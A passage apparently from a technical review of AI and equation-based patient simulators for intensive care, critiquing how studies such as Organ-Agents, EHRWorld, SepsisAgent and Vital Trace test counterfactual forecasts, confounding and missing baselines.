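Editing a single measurement causes a similar problem. In *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model on the records of more than 300,000 patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital. For patients admitted with COVID-19 in 2023, they raised age, C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) or creatinine, one at a time, and used the model to simulate seven days of care. When they added 5 mg/dL to a patient's creatinine, an increase that usually indicates severe kidney failure, the patient's potassium and earlier kidney tests stayed the same.

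Simulated deaths rose with each of the three edits. Prescriptions of the antiviral remdesivir fell as creatinine rose, which the researchers had expected because guidelines advised caution in patients with poor kidney function. The model had evidently learned how doctors prescribe as well as how patients fare, so its forecast for a patient with worse kidney function also reflects changes in simulated prescribing. To isolate the effect of kidney function on survival, a user would have to hold the prescriptions fixed.

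Akagi and colleagues could check only whether each change went in the expected direction, since nobody can observe what happens to an edited patient. They had expected that raising a patient's age would make remdesivir use and a long hospital stay more likely, but found no consistent trend in either. They suggest this was because the patients were already old and infection-control rules kept even mild cases in hospital. That may be right, but checking direction is not a very demanding test if a failed prediction is so easy to explain afterwards. They did not simulate alternative treatments, citing "unresolved methodological challenges".

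### What a correct simulator would have to do

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq et al., 2026) sets a precise standard for digital twins, which are simulators that predict how a real process will respond to different actions. A twin is "interventionally correct" if, for every starting state x₀ and every sequence of treatments a, the simulated trajectory X̂(x₀, a) has the same distribution as the real trajectory X(a) given X₀ = x₀. Here X₀ is the patient's initial data, and X(a) is the trajectory that would follow if the patient received those treatments.

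This standard concerns averages and spreads, so it does not address the counterfactual. If 25% of patients like this one would die under treatment, 25% of a correct twin's runs should end in death, but no run has to match any particular patient.

In an appendix, Cornish and colleagues discuss a complication that arises when a twin is used at the bedside. Ten hours into a stay, the record already contains treatments that the staff chose, partly for reasons nobody recorded. A twin can be right about patients who receive those treatments at random but wrong about patients who received them because a nurse was worried. Developers would have to decide which group the twin should match. If a clinician opens the simulator halfway through a stay, it should match the patients whom the staff chose to treat.

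Hospital records alone cannot show that a twin is correct. In the example, 50 patients did not get the drug. If they had, perhaps all of them would have died, or perhaps none. The hospital's records would be identical either way, so no analysis of them can show which is true, however many patients they cover. Cornish and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any sequence of treatments that some patients in the data did not receive.

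Researchers usually handle this by assuming no unmeasured confounding. In medicine, this means that the data capture all the information clinicians use to choose treatments (Taufiq, 2024, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*). A randomized trial makes the assumption true by design, because chance determines who gets which treatment. The assumption also holds when the recorded state of a process fully determines what happens next, as in some engineering problems. It is much harder to defend when the data come from patients' medical records.

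If the assumption is false, comparing simulators with past patients can favor the wrong one. In the example, a simulator that correctly forecasts 25% mortality under treatment appears off by 9 points, because 34% of the treated patients died, while one that has learned the confounding forecasts 34% and appears perfect. Cornish and colleagues illustrate this with a fleet of cars whose drivers brake hard only when their brake pads are new. A simulator that doesn't account for worn pads would fit the fleet's data best, but it would be dangerous to rely on in a car with worn pads.

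### Proving a simulator wrong

Cornish and colleagues therefore try to falsify simulators instead of certifying them. They look for statements that must be true if the simulator is correct, then test whether the data contradict them. This method works even when the data are confounded.

The method builds on worst-case bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. In the example, 17 of the 50 treated patients died. If the staff had treated the other 50 as well, somewhere between none and all of them would have died:

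- Lowest possible mortality if everyone gets the drug: (17 + 0) / 100 = 17%
- Highest possible mortality if everyone gets the drug: (17 + 50) / 100 = 67%

A simulator that forecasts 10% is wrong, whatever the staff's reasons for choosing whom to treat. A forecast of 34% can't be ruled out, even though the true figure in this example is 25%.

By the same reasoning, mortality without the drug lies between 13% and 63%. The drug could therefore lower mortality by up to 46 percentage points or raise it by up to 54, a wider range than for either mortality rate alone. Worst-case bounds like these always include the possibility that a treatment has no effect.

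The method has a further limit with simulators trained on hospital records. A forecast that reproduces the death rate among treated patients always falls within the bounds, because records can never rule out an absence of confounding, and without confounding that forecast would be correct. The method can therefore catch a simulator that fits the records badly, but not one that fits them perfectly and whose only fault is that its predicted treatment effects are distorted by the staff's reasons for treating patients. That distortion is the most worrying fault in a simulator like Organ-Agents.

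Stronger assumptions allow stronger tests, but the results are only as reliable as those assumptions. Suppose doctors are confident that giving the drug to the 50 untreated patients would not have raised the number of deaths above the 13 that occurred. The upper bound then drops to 30%, and the simulator that forecasts 34% fails. Cornish and colleagues mention a related option, sensitivity analysis, in which researchers assume a limit on how strong the hidden confounding can be.

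### The Pulse sepsis test

Cornish and colleagues tried their method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator that teachers and researchers use. Pulse is built on equations and contains no language model. The researchers selected 11,677 people with sepsis from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database, and followed their first four hours in intensive care. They sorted each hour's fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels per treatment, giving 25 combinations.

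With 25 options an hour, there are 390,625 possible four-hour sequences, so very few patients receive any one of them. This is a problem for Manski's bounds, which get wider as the share of patients on the treatment in question gets smaller. The team's solution was to derive bounds for narrower groups. They follow each patient for as long as the actual treatment matches the sequence of interest, and keep only those whose measurements up to that point stay within chosen ranges. In such a group, the share who receive the full sequence can be much larger. If it is 30%, the bounds span 70% of the possible range, and even bounds that wide sometimes refuted Pulse. (Bounds also need a highest and lowest possible value, which blood tests lack, so the researchers capped each measurement at its 20th and 80th percentiles.)

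They used 583 patients to choose the hypotheses and kept the other 11,094 for testing. Each hypothesis stated that Pulse's average for one measurement, under one treatment sequence and in one group of patients, did not fall below the lower bound or did not exceed the upper one. They generated 26,115 simulated trajectories and rejected 85 of 1,442 hypotheses, with at most a 5% chance of even one false rejection:

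| Measurement | Hypotheses tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 94 | 24 |
| Sodium | 94 | 21 |
| Potassium | 94 | 13 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 |
| Calcium, glucose, bicarbonate and carbon dioxide pressure | 344 | 15 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen pressure, diastolic and mean blood pressure | 576 | 0 |

Pulse's chloride and skin temperature were consistently too low, and its sodium and glucose too high. Manski's original bounds would have led to only 22 rejections out of 690. The team's own count was 85, which rose to 281 with a less cautious calculation of the statistical uncertainty.

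These failures are real, and a developer could act on them, but they may have little to do with treatment. The version of Pulse in the study lets a user set the starting heart rate, breathing rate, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure, along with age, sex and weight. All other measurements start at default values, and they account for all but two of the 85 rejections. The most likely explanation is that many simulated patients had the wrong blood chemistry from the beginning, whether or not Pulse handles fluid and vasopressors correctly.

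The zeros in the table do not show that the forecasts are correct either, since a wrong forecast can easily fall inside wide bounds. The study also confirms that a forecast's closeness to data from past patients is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In one pair of bicarbonate forecasts, the bounds ruled out the one closer to the observed values but not the one further away.

### What can justify a causal claim

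Epidemiologists often estimate treatment effects from records, and the same methods could support a simulator. If the hospital in the example had recorded severity, an analyst could compare treated and untreated patients within each severity group, weight the groups by size, and get the correct mortality rates of 25% and 35%. These estimates would still be fragile because there are so few patients. The 10% mortality among treated mild patients reflects a single death, and one more would erase the drug's apparent benefit in that group.

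For treatments that change from hour to hour, the corresponding method is the g-formula. The analyst predicts the next measurements from the patient's history and the planned treatment, adds them to the history, applies the next planned treatment, and repeats this many times to get an average. Fan and colleagues point out that a step-by-step simulator already does this calculation when a user fixes the treatments. The average it produces is the true effect of the plan if the simulator's predictions are accurate and three conditions hold:

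- **Consistency:** the treatment in the simulation is the same thing as the treatment in the records.
- **Exchangeability:** at each step, patients with the same recorded history are otherwise alike, whether or not they got the treatment.
- **Positivity:** some patients with each relevant history did get the treatment.

If exchangeability or positivity fails, the simulator reproduces the staff's past habits in choosing treatments. Unless both conditions can be defended for Organ-Agents, this concern applies to all its forecasts under alternative treatments, including those in the test of fluid timing.

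Positivity is the easiest of the three to check. In the sepsis data for the Pulse test, patients received the highest level of vasopressor with no fluid in only 145 of 46,708 patient-hours. A simulator trained on those data would still produce a forecast for that combination, and the forecast would look like any other. Fan and colleagues describe a system called CaMeWM that accepts a treatment plan only if the records contain enough similar patients who received it. Any simulator that lets users edit treatments would benefit from a similar check.

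An emulated trial makes the question more precise. Before the analysis, researchers describe the randomized trial they would ideally run, including who is eligible, which treatments they are comparing and when follow-up starts. They then look for patients in the records who fit. For the man with pneumonia, the trial might enroll patients whose blood pressure is still below 65 after the recommended fluid, and compare another half liter with norepinephrine within the hour. Emulating a trial prevents several common mistakes, such as comparing patients at different stages of illness, but it does not remove confounding by unrecorded factors.

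Comparison with real randomized trials is more convincing. A developer could simulate both arms of CLOVERS, for example, and check whether the simulated difference in mortality matches the real one. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) reports a similar comparison on a large scale, using models that predict the results of whole trials instead of individual trajectories. The test set came from a collection of 9,996 comparisons between trial arms in 7,207 registered trials. Each model predicted the difference between two arms, once with the treatments named and once with them hidden. The score is the fraction by which naming the treatments reduces the squared error.

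A conventional model trained on the registry had 21% less error than a trivial baseline, but its score was −0.12, so naming the treatments did not help it. It had learned what results trials of a certain kind tend to produce. Claude Sonnet 5, a large language model that received only the trial protocols, scored 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.31. In a related test, Koyun swapped the two arms in the prompt, and the model's prediction changed sign in 86% of cases. The model's predictions do seem to depend on which treatment each arm received, although its training data may have included some of the results. The model was also overconfident, as its 90% ranges contained the true result only 70% of the time.

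The test depends on randomization. In ordinary hospital records, hiding a treatment can make forecasts worse even if the treatment has no effect, because receiving the treatment may be a sign of severity. Developers of patient simulators also cannot simply adopt the test, because, according to Koyun, no public benchmark links detailed patient records to trial results. A good score is only a minimum requirement, because a model could get one by picking up on something that merely tends to accompany a treatment. The score also does not show what would have happened to an individual patient.

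Even without this evidence, editing an input can suggest hypotheses. If adding norepinephrine lowers the forecast blood pressure, the simulator has probably learned to associate the drug with severe illness, and the clinician has good reason to distrust its other treatment forecasts. If extra fluid raises the forecast pressure in most patients but not in those with heart failure, researchers could look for the same pattern in an emulated trial, and eventually in a randomized one.

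## Tests against past patients and physicians' ratings

Chang and colleagues tested Organ-Agents only on past patients' records. They measured how close its forecasts came to the recorded values, whether it reproduced typical sequences of organ failure, how realistic physicians found its output, and what happened when they changed the timing of fluid. Only the fluid test concerns the effect of a treatment. The other tests still matter for oversight, because a clinician has little reason to watch or correct a simulator whose forecasts are no better than the patient's last recorded values.

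### Forecast accuracy

The team drew 15,029 intensive-care patients from the Boston database, 7,134 of them with sepsis, and reports results for 4,509 "held-out" patients. That is 30% of the total, but the test set was 15%, so the figure probably includes the validation set, which developers normally use to choose settings. Over 12-hour simulations, the mean squared error averaged 0.12 and was below 0.16 in every organ system. The abstract describes the 0.16 as an average, but the results section describes it as a median. Among the systems whose individual errors are reported, the liver had the lowest, 0.092, and the circulation the highest, 0.150. Errors rose only slightly in patients with high SOFA scores.

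The paper does not give the scale of these errors. As with the confidence scores, the team most likely divided each variable by its standard deviation, so 0.16 means a typical miss of 0.4 standard deviations, or about 7 beats per minute if heart rate has a standard deviation of 18. On that scale, forecasting the average value for every patient would give an error of 1. An error of 0.16 is well below that, but much of the variation is between patients, so a patient's earlier results already help predict later ones. For example, the woman in the paper's appendix had a creatinine of 3.8, far above normal, and anyone who has seen that result can guess that it will still be high half a day later.

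Other errors in the same paper are hard to reconcile with 0.12. When the team varied the length of the input, the lowest error for organ agents without the three helpers was 0.464. In the comparison of base models, Qwen3-8B had an error of 0.364 after training on only 600 examples. If these figures were on one scale, adding the helpers would have cut the error by about three quarters, which seems like a lot when the helpers mostly choose extra variables and make small adjustments. The team may have used different scales, time steps or variables in each experiment.

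### The missing baseline

Gaps in the half-hourly records are filled with the last result, which favors a forecast that repeats the last value. In *ICare-DT*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that in 400 intensive-care stays from another database, recorded heart rate changed in 57% of hours, but recorded creatinine changed in only 4%, or about once a day.

If a laboratory runs a blood test once a day, a 12-hour simulation has an even chance of containing a new result. When no result arrives, a last-value forecast, which uses no physiology, has no error at any of the 24 steps. When one does arrive, it comes halfway through on average. Overall, the forecast is therefore exactly right at three quarters of the steps. If a new result typically differs from the old one by half a standard deviation, the mean squared error is 0.25 × 0.5² ≈ 0.06, well below 0.16.

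Organ-Agents forecasts dozens of laboratory variables, so this effect could account for much of its low average error. Chang and colleagues do not report a last-value forecast. They compare Organ-Agents only with other language models and with reduced versions of itself. The missing number matters because it determines the simulator's skill:

skill = 1 − (simulator's error ÷ error of the last-value forecast)

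Organ-Agents' error of 0.12 gives a skill of 0.4 if the last-value forecast has an error of 0.20, but −0.2 if that forecast has an error of 0.10. In the second case, clinicians would do better to use the last value in the chart. The team could calculate the skill from data it already has, ideally counting only the moments when someone took a new measurement.

Other researchers do include this baseline. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026) uses it for forecasts of laboratory results a week ahead, and Makarov and colleagues compared DT-GPT with it. In intensive care, DT-GPT beat the baseline on all three variables, which the team had chosen partly because they vary the most.

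DT-GPT did less well on some events doctors worry about. In patients with lung cancer, it was worse than the last-value forecast at predicting a high white cell count (AUROC 0.58 against 0.62). For critically low hemoglobin, which occurred in 1.2% of cases, its AUROC was 0.51, about the same as chance. Part of the problem may be that DT-GPT averages 30 generated trajectories, so a sharp drop in three of them barely lowers the average.

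In the lung cancer data, picking the best of the 30 trajectories in hindsight would have reduced the error by 26%. Makarov and colleagues suggest that a human expert could select the most realistic trajectory. They did not test this form of oversight, and an expert choosing before the outcome was known could not expect the full 26% reduction.

### Two hospitals in Tianjin

Chang and colleagues also ran Organ-Agents on 22,689 intensive-care patients from two hospitals in Tianjin, China. The mean squared error rose by 20 to 30% for the circulatory, respiratory and nervous systems, and hardly at all for the liver and metabolism. Because these errors are squared, the typical error for the first three systems grew by only about 10 to 14%. That would be a good result for a model applied in a new country.

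The description of the Chinese data makes the results on them harder to interpret. Of the 63 variables, only the vital signs were recorded over time. If each patient had just one set of liver and metabolic results, those values would never change during a simulation, which could explain why forecasts for these systems stayed so accurate. The list also lacks body temperature and the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for level of consciousness. The nervous-system agent mainly forecasts these two measurements, so it is unclear what its error refers to.

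A model's error can also rise only modestly on new data even though the model no longer predicts better than the patient's last measured value. ICare-DT, a conventional neural network, forecasts whether a vital sign will cross a threshold. On the database that supplied its training data, it beat the last measured value in 11 of 12 comparisons. When Li and colleagues applied it to MIMIC-IV without retraining, it was better in only one of nine comparisons and worse in two.

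### Chains of events

The best evidence that Organ-Agents does more than copy the last value is a test of whether it reproduces sequences of events, because a forecast that only repeats the last value never shows a change. The team defined three sequences, which begin or end with low blood pressure, high lactate or low oxygen. In the first, systolic pressure drops, creatinine and potassium rise, the heart slows, and the pressure drops further. For each sequence, the team selected 100 patients and measured the share of events that the simulator reproduced in the right order, with a tolerance of three steps. The scores were 0.86 for low pressure, 0.79 for high lactate and 0.84 for low oxygen.

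The simulated events were off by less than 1.9 hours on average. If real events are spread evenly over the 12 hours, always guessing the midpoint would be off by 3 hours on average, so the simulator predicted timing better than that guess would.

However, the team included only patients who had gone through at least three events of the sequence. Suppose that systolic pressure falls below 90 in 100 patients and 20 of them then follow the sequence. The test would cover only those 20. A simulator that forecast the full sequence for everyone would get a perfect score on the test but raise 80 false alarms among the 100 patients. To rule this out, the team would need to include patients whose pressure dropped and then recovered.

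A related test used seven early-warning programs that the team had trained on real trajectories to predict sepsis. The best had an AUROC of 0.92 on real trajectories, 0.91 on simulated ones and 0.89 on trajectories simulated under a different treatment. But the team decided which simulated patients had sepsis by applying the diagnostic criteria to the simulated data, so a program could get credit for predicting sepsis in a simulated patient whose real counterpart never had it. The result suggests that the simulated measurements are consistent with one another, but not that they match the real patient's measurements.

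### What the physicians rated

Fifteen critical care physicians each rated 30 simulations from 1 to 5. The average was 3.9 for realism and 3.7 for physiological coherence, meaning how well the organs' measurements fit together. The physicians were stricter about some organs, such as the kidneys and liver, where they expected related measurements to move together more closely.

These ratings are hard to interpret because the paper mentions no real trajectories among the 30, so we can't tell whether real ones would have scored 4.0 or 4.8. Mixing real and simulated trajectories without labels would have answered this with little extra work. High ratings for realism also don't establish accuracy, since a simulation in which a patient recovers and one in which the same patient deteriorates can both look realistic, though at most one is right.

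The physicians also rated the Correlator's choices of outside variables, in 24 steps from five patients. These ratings correlated with those for realism (0.75) and coherence (0.80), which Chang and colleagues take as evidence that better choices lead to better simulations. This interpretation fits another of their results, in which the Correlator's choices led to lower errors than a fixed list of variables, but physicians who tend to give high marks for everything would produce the same correlation. Chang and colleagues also do not explain how they paired ratings from five patients with ratings from 30.

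### Early and delayed fluid

Since nobody can observe the counterfactual, Chang and colleagues compared simulated patients with similar real ones:

1. They sorted patients with sepsis into an early group, who received fluid within an hour of diagnosis, and a delayed group, who received it after three to six hours.
2. They simulated each patient under the other group's timing.
3. They matched the simulated patients with real patients who had actually received fluid at that time, using a propensity score. This is the estimated probability, given a patient's recorded characteristics, of receiving a particular treatment.
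4. They compared the measurements and APACHE II scores of the simulated and real patients.

The errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.31 for early fluid and from 0.18 to 0.32 for delayed fluid. The team concludes that the simulator has "strong counterfactual simulation capabilities".

It is not clear how the team changed the timing, since the paper prints no edited prompt and its table of variables omits intravenous fluid. According to the methods section, the team collected each patient's measurements until discharge from intensive care "or onset of sepsis". If the records of patients with sepsis stopped at onset, the agents never learned from them what happens after fluid is given for sepsis. The discussion section describes a different method, in which counterfactual trajectories come from "a library of similar patients". If the team produced them that way, comparing them with similar patients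 would be close to circular.

The errors are also surprisingly small for a comparison between different people. If the variables are in standard deviations, two unrelated patients have an average squared difference of 2. An average of 0.3 would require a correlation of 0.85 between matched patients. Matching on propensity scores does not produce such close pairs, because two people can be equally likely to get early fluid and have very different kidneys. The team probably compared group averages, in which most individual differences cancel out. Such a comparison is a poor test of whether the simulator is right for one patient.

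Would a simulator that ignored the edit have passed? Suppose that early fluid raises mean arterial pressure by 2 mmHg compared with delayed fluid, that the pressure has a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, and that all other sources of error add up to 0.18:

| Simulator | Simulated effect of early fluid | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the effect right | +2 mmHg | 0.18 |
| Ignores the edit | 0 | 0.18 + (2/12)² = 0.21 |
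| Gets the effect backwards | −2 mmHg | 0.18 + (4/12)² = 0.29 |

All three errors fall within the range the team reports for early fluid. A much larger effect would reveal the faults in the second and third simulators, but the CLOVERS trial suggests that differences between fluid strategies can be small, at least for mortality.

The APACHE II comparison has the same weakness. The differences between simulated and real scores were not significant, but the paper does not report how many patients it compared, and small samples often miss real differences. Part of the score depends on age and chronic illness, which fluid cannot change. The paper also does not report whether the real early and delayed groups differed from each other. If their scores were similar, a simulator whose output did not change with the edit would match both.

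As a simple control, the team could rerun the same patients without the edit and compare the results with the same matched patients. If the error stayed the same, the edit did not help reduce it.

Another of the team's experiments shows that the simulator uses its drug record to some extent. Without the record, the error for the circulation rose from 0.150 to 0.170. Removing basic facts such as age and medical history raised the error more, to 0.179. Because of confounding, the simulator's use of the drug record does not show that it has learned what the drugs do.

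Li and colleagues built a test that explicitly compares methods with a forecast of no effect. They replaced the treatments in real records with simulated doses and added responses of known size to the measurements, so they knew the true effect for every patient. They then used 16 standard methods to predict the response to a dosing schedule that no patient had received. None did better than predicting zero. A method that had information about the general form of the responses explained 30 to 40% of the variation at one effect size. The fluid test is easier in one respect, because both timings occur in the records. Still, zero effect is a serious baseline, and Organ-Agents has not been compared with it.

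### EHRWorld and the discharge diagnosis

*EHRWorld*, from February 2026, simulates patients with one fine-tuned language model instead of a team of agents. The model comes in versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and its training data come from about 110,000 hospital stays in MIMIC-IV. At each step, the user enters a set of orders, and the model generates a result for each test ordered. Treatments produce no immediate output, but they enter the patient's history and can influence later results.

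This design avoids the problem of filled-in values because the researchers score a forecast only when the real patient had a test. They simulated 579 hospital stays from admission to discharge. Their main error measure divides the difference between forecast and measurement by the average of the two. The largest version of EHRWorld had an average error of 0.262, about the same as forecasting 100 when the true value is 130. GPT-5.2, a general model without fine-tuning, averaged 0.348, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.299.

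The gap is wider on the paper's headline score, where EHRWorld got 0.765 and GPT-5.2 got 0.618. About four fifths of that difference comes from text results such as bacterial cultures, where fine-tuning may help partly by teaching the model how this hospital words its reports. For numerical results, EHRWorld was within 25% of the true value 72% of the time and GPT-5.2 67% of the time. A 25% margin is a poor test for some variables. If a patient's true sodium is 140, any forecast from 105 to 175 counts as a success, and few patients ever have a level outside that range. If true potassium is a normal 4.0, a forecast of 3.0, which is low, also counts as a success.

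The comparison again lacks a last-value forecast, and also lacks any conventional model trained on the same data. A test on sudden changes shows that EHRWorld does more than repeat the previous value. When a value had changed by more than half since the previous measurement, repeating the old value would always miss the 25% margin, but EHRWorld was within it 70% of the time. But some of these successes may be easy. If a patient's glucose falls from 300 to 140, a simulator that always generates typical values will get the second number right.

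The most serious problem is that the simulator's initial input can include diagnoses made later in the hospital stay. The researchers used another language model to extract each patient's diagnoses from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of the stay. If a man arrives with a fever and his kidneys fail on the third day, the simulator may have "acute kidney injury" in its input from the first hour. A clinician using it on the day of admission could not supply that information, so the published accuracy is probably too optimistic for real use. All the models in the comparison faced the same task, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the reported error.

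During the test, the real record determines which tests and treatments come next, and these orders also contain hints. If doctors kept repeating a lactate test, they were probably worried, and the model can use this information. The test set also leaves out many of the most complicated patients, because the researchers removed stays that were unusually long or had unusually many events.

In the paper, EHRWorld's forecasts were within 25% of the true value 81% of the time when it received the patient's real results after each step, compared with 72% when it had to build on its own output. This bears directly on oversight because replacing simulated values with real ones as they arrive raises the share of forecasts within that range by about nine percentage points.

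### SepsisAgent and its simulator

In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, from May 2026, the language model uses a separate simulator, a small recurrent network that reads a patient's history one step at a time and updates a summary of it. The simulator forecasts how 42 variables will change over the next four hours for a given dose of fluid and vasopressor. The team trained SepsisAgent, a language model, specifically to choose doses with the simulator's help.

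To judge the choices from old records, the researchers used three versions of what are called off-policy estimates. Higher is better in each:

| Who chooses the doses | Doubly robust | Weighted importance sampling | Weighted per-decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients' own clinicians | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained for the task, no simulator | 7.79 | 7.34 | 18.76 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, no simulator | 8.17 | 9.09 | 13.98 |
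| Gemini-3-Flash with simulator | 4.05 | 10.01 | 11.33 |
| SepsisAgent | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 |

The first estimate for Gemini-3-Flash fell by half with the simulator while the second rose, so these two estimates don't establish whether the simulator helped.

Weighted importance sampling gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled what the new decision-maker would have chosen. Over a long stay, few patients match closely. If a model always picks one dose and the clinicians gave that dose half the time, the chance that they agree at all 12 steps is 1 in 4,096. The test set has 725 episodes, so probably none would match throughout. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving other doses some probability, but the result then depends on how they assign those probabilities, which the paper does not explain for language models that name a single dose. The doubly robust version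 adds a second model that estimates the value of each dose, so that model's errors can affect the result.

The per-decision version, as printed, has a different problem. At each step it averages the rewards over the patients still in the data, then adds up these averages. Suppose two patients survive and each earns 15 points on leaving, one after the first step and the other after the second. The average per patient is 15, but the formula gives 15/2 for the first step and 15/1 for the second, or 22.5 in total. This may be why the clinicians' own decisions score about 5 on two estimates and almost 11 on the third.

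The table also shows that an untrained model with 4 billion parameters does better than the clinicians on all three estimates, although its choices followed the sepsis guidelines 78% of the time and theirs 95%. This is much more likely to mean that the estimates are unreliable than that the model treats sepsis better than intensive-care doctors do. The estimates also depend on the records capturing the clinicians' reasons for each dose.

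Access to the simulator alone slightly raised the rate of extreme overdosing in all three general models tested. Extreme overdosing means giving a high vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The researchers also sampled 241 episodes and asked four emergency medicine experts, two of them physicians, to check the failures. The experts confirmed overdosing in 7.1% of episodes for o3, 7.8% for Gemini-3-Flash and 10.3% for GPT-4.1-mini, all with simulator access, compared with 0.8% for SepsisAgent.

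The researchers attribute this to general models favoring a quick improvement in the simulated blood pressure without accounting for the longer-term harm. This is plausible, but the expert review did not include the same models without the simulator. The experts also seem to have checked only cases that a rule had already flagged, so they may have missed other kinds of mistake.

A printed example shows what an overseer might catch. SepsisAgent is treating a 76-year-old man and asks the simulator about three doses of fluid, with no vasopressor:

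| | Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Platelets (thousand/μL) | Urine in 4 hours (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 2.6 | 151 | 600 |
| Forecast, low dose | 70 | 2.3 | 59 | 56 |
| Forecast, medium dose | 81 | 2.8 | 220 | 1,719 |
| Forecast, very high dose | 83 | 1.3 | 181 | 679 |

SepsisAgent picks the very high dose because it leads to better blood pressure and lactate. But physicians wouldn't believe that a little less fluid cuts a man's platelets to 59 in four hours, or that a medium dose produces 30 times as much urine as a low one. These differences look like random variation between runs, and the differences in blood pressure and lactate may be random too.

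The next step supports this suspicion. After the man receives the very high dose, his heart rate is 54, but the forecast for that dose was 82. The new values apparently come from the same simulator, since they include an impossible liver enzyme level of −10.7. At hour 48, SepsisAgent finds no evidence of acute kidney injury, although his creatinine has risen from 1.1 to 1.6 mg/dL, which meets the usual definition. It again chooses the very high dose of fluid.

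A clinician with access to this text could have caught all of these problems. Running each option 20 times and showing the averages would also have made it much easier to see which differences came from the fluid.

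## Experiments that change the input and measure the response

A clinician can run a small experiment on a simulator by editing its input and rerunning it. The experiment does not require waiting for a patient's outcome, and anyone with access to the program can repeat it. It can show what the output depends on and whether that dependence makes medical sense. The most relevant published example in intensive care comes from Vital Trace, a system of language-model agents. Vital Trace predicts risks but does not simulate the patient's full physiology, so its results apply only partly to Organ-Agents.

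### Vital Trace and four invented recoveries

Qu and Färber (2026), in *Vital Trace*, describe a system that estimates the chance that a patient will receive a vasopressor, breathing support or kidney support within a set number of hours, plus the chance of any of these. It does not forecast blood pressure or lactate. Whenever a measurement crosses a threshold or changes its trend, four agents run in turn, all using the same language model:

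- The **Router** picks up to three relevant rules from a list of 21 that the researchers wrote. One rule applies when mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg.
- The **Reasoner** estimates the risks from the latest data, the selected rules and a short record of the patient's condition.
- The **Auditor** checks the estimates against the rules. Ordinary software makes the final pass-or-fail decision, and a failure sends the case back for another attempt.
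- The **Steward** updates the record of the patient's condition, which consists of five scores from 0 to 5 for circulation, breathing, kidneys, metabolism and inflammation.

Qu and Färber used 1,000 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV and 1,000 from another database, eICU. At each step they made the patient look better in one of four ways:

- They raised a mean arterial pressure below 65 to 75.
- They changed a rising lactate to a stable one of at most 2.0.
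- They lowered a high or rising creatinine by a fifth, though not below 0.8, and marked it as stable.
- They raised an oxygen saturation below 92% to 95%, and lowered a breathing rate above 24 to 20.

They call these edits counterfactual perturbations, although the edits change measurements and not treatments. They then counted how often the predicted risk fell, as it should after a recovery. The table sets those counts beside each system's AUROC:

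| System and language model | Risk fell, MIMIC-IV | Risk fell, eICU | AUROC, MIMIC-IV | AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, Llama-3.3-70B | 71% | 70% | 0.614 | 0.487 |
| Agents without rules, Llama-3.3-70B | 78% | 78% | 0.768 | 0.535 |
| Vital Trace, Llama-3.3-70B | 85% | 83% | 0.834 | 0.637 |
| Vital Trace, ClinicalCamel-70B | 81% | 84% | 0.625 | 0.544 |

With Llama, Vital Trace did better than the two simpler arrangements, but the risk still did not fall in roughly one in six checks. Some of the improvement may be built in, because raising the pressure from below 65 to 75 can deactivate the rule under which the Reasoner treats low pressure as a concern. The test therefore partly checks whether the agents follow their own rules.

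The last row shows that ClinicalCamel had the highest consistency of any model on eICU but an AUROC only slightly better than chance. A model can evidently respond to edits in the expected direction and still be almost useless at predicting which patients will need treatment.

All four edits describe recoveries. Qu and Färber didn't try an edit that should leave the risk unchanged, and their count doesn't include how far the risk moved. They also report no repeat runs. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the models choose each fragment of text, to 0.1, which is low but still allows some variation between runs. If an edit had no effect, this variation alone would still make the risk fall in up to half of the checks.

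### An engine that repeats itself exactly

The equation-based Pulse engine, which Cornish and colleagues tested on sepsis, always gives exactly the same output for the same input, so any difference in output after an edit to the input comes from that edit. Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026) used this property in *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes in the Pulse Physiology Engine*.

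The team varied seven inputs: heart rate, systolic and diastolic pressure, breathing rate, the volume of each breath, the oxygen concentration, and the pressure that the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths. Each series of eight runs started from one combination of settings, then changed one input per run until all seven had changed. The team ran 20 series for each of eight virtual patients (a male and a female body, each with healthy lungs or one of three degrees of lung failure), for a total of 1,280 runs.

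Only 663 runs, about 52%, passed every automatic check for plausible and stable output. The share ranged from 42 of 160 for the healthy woman to 144 of 160 for the man with moderate lung failure. Three kinds of failure stand out:

- In about a fifth of runs, the volume of air per breath kept changing from one breath to the next. Changing how the simulated ventilator detects the patient's own effort to breathe stabilized 78% of the affected settings that the team reran.
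- In 20 runs the calculation broke down completely, always in the male body. Lowering his blood volume from 4.8 to 4.4 liters prevented all 20 breakdowns.
- On pure oxygen, the blood's oxygen pressure was often still rising when the two-minute recording ended. After five minutes it had leveled off in 40 of 44 reruns with healthy lungs, although in three of those it leveled off above 1,400 mmHg, which is impossible at sea level.

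The oxygen result shows that reading the forecast too early after editing a treatment can give the wrong size of effect. The team also compared the settings it submitted with the ones Pulse stored, and all 10,160 that reached the engine matched. A similar check would be valuable in Organ-Agents, where the unit of the drug times is unclear.

The atlas tests whether Pulse behaves plausibly but does not compare it with patients. It also barely overlaps with the earlier sepsis study, since nearly all of that study's rejections concern outputs the atlas does not cover. A run that passes every check can therefore still be wrong about a real patient. When Pulse breaks down, the failure is at least easy to find because there is no usable output, whereas a language model given equally extreme input would probably still give a normal-looking number.

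### The same input, run again

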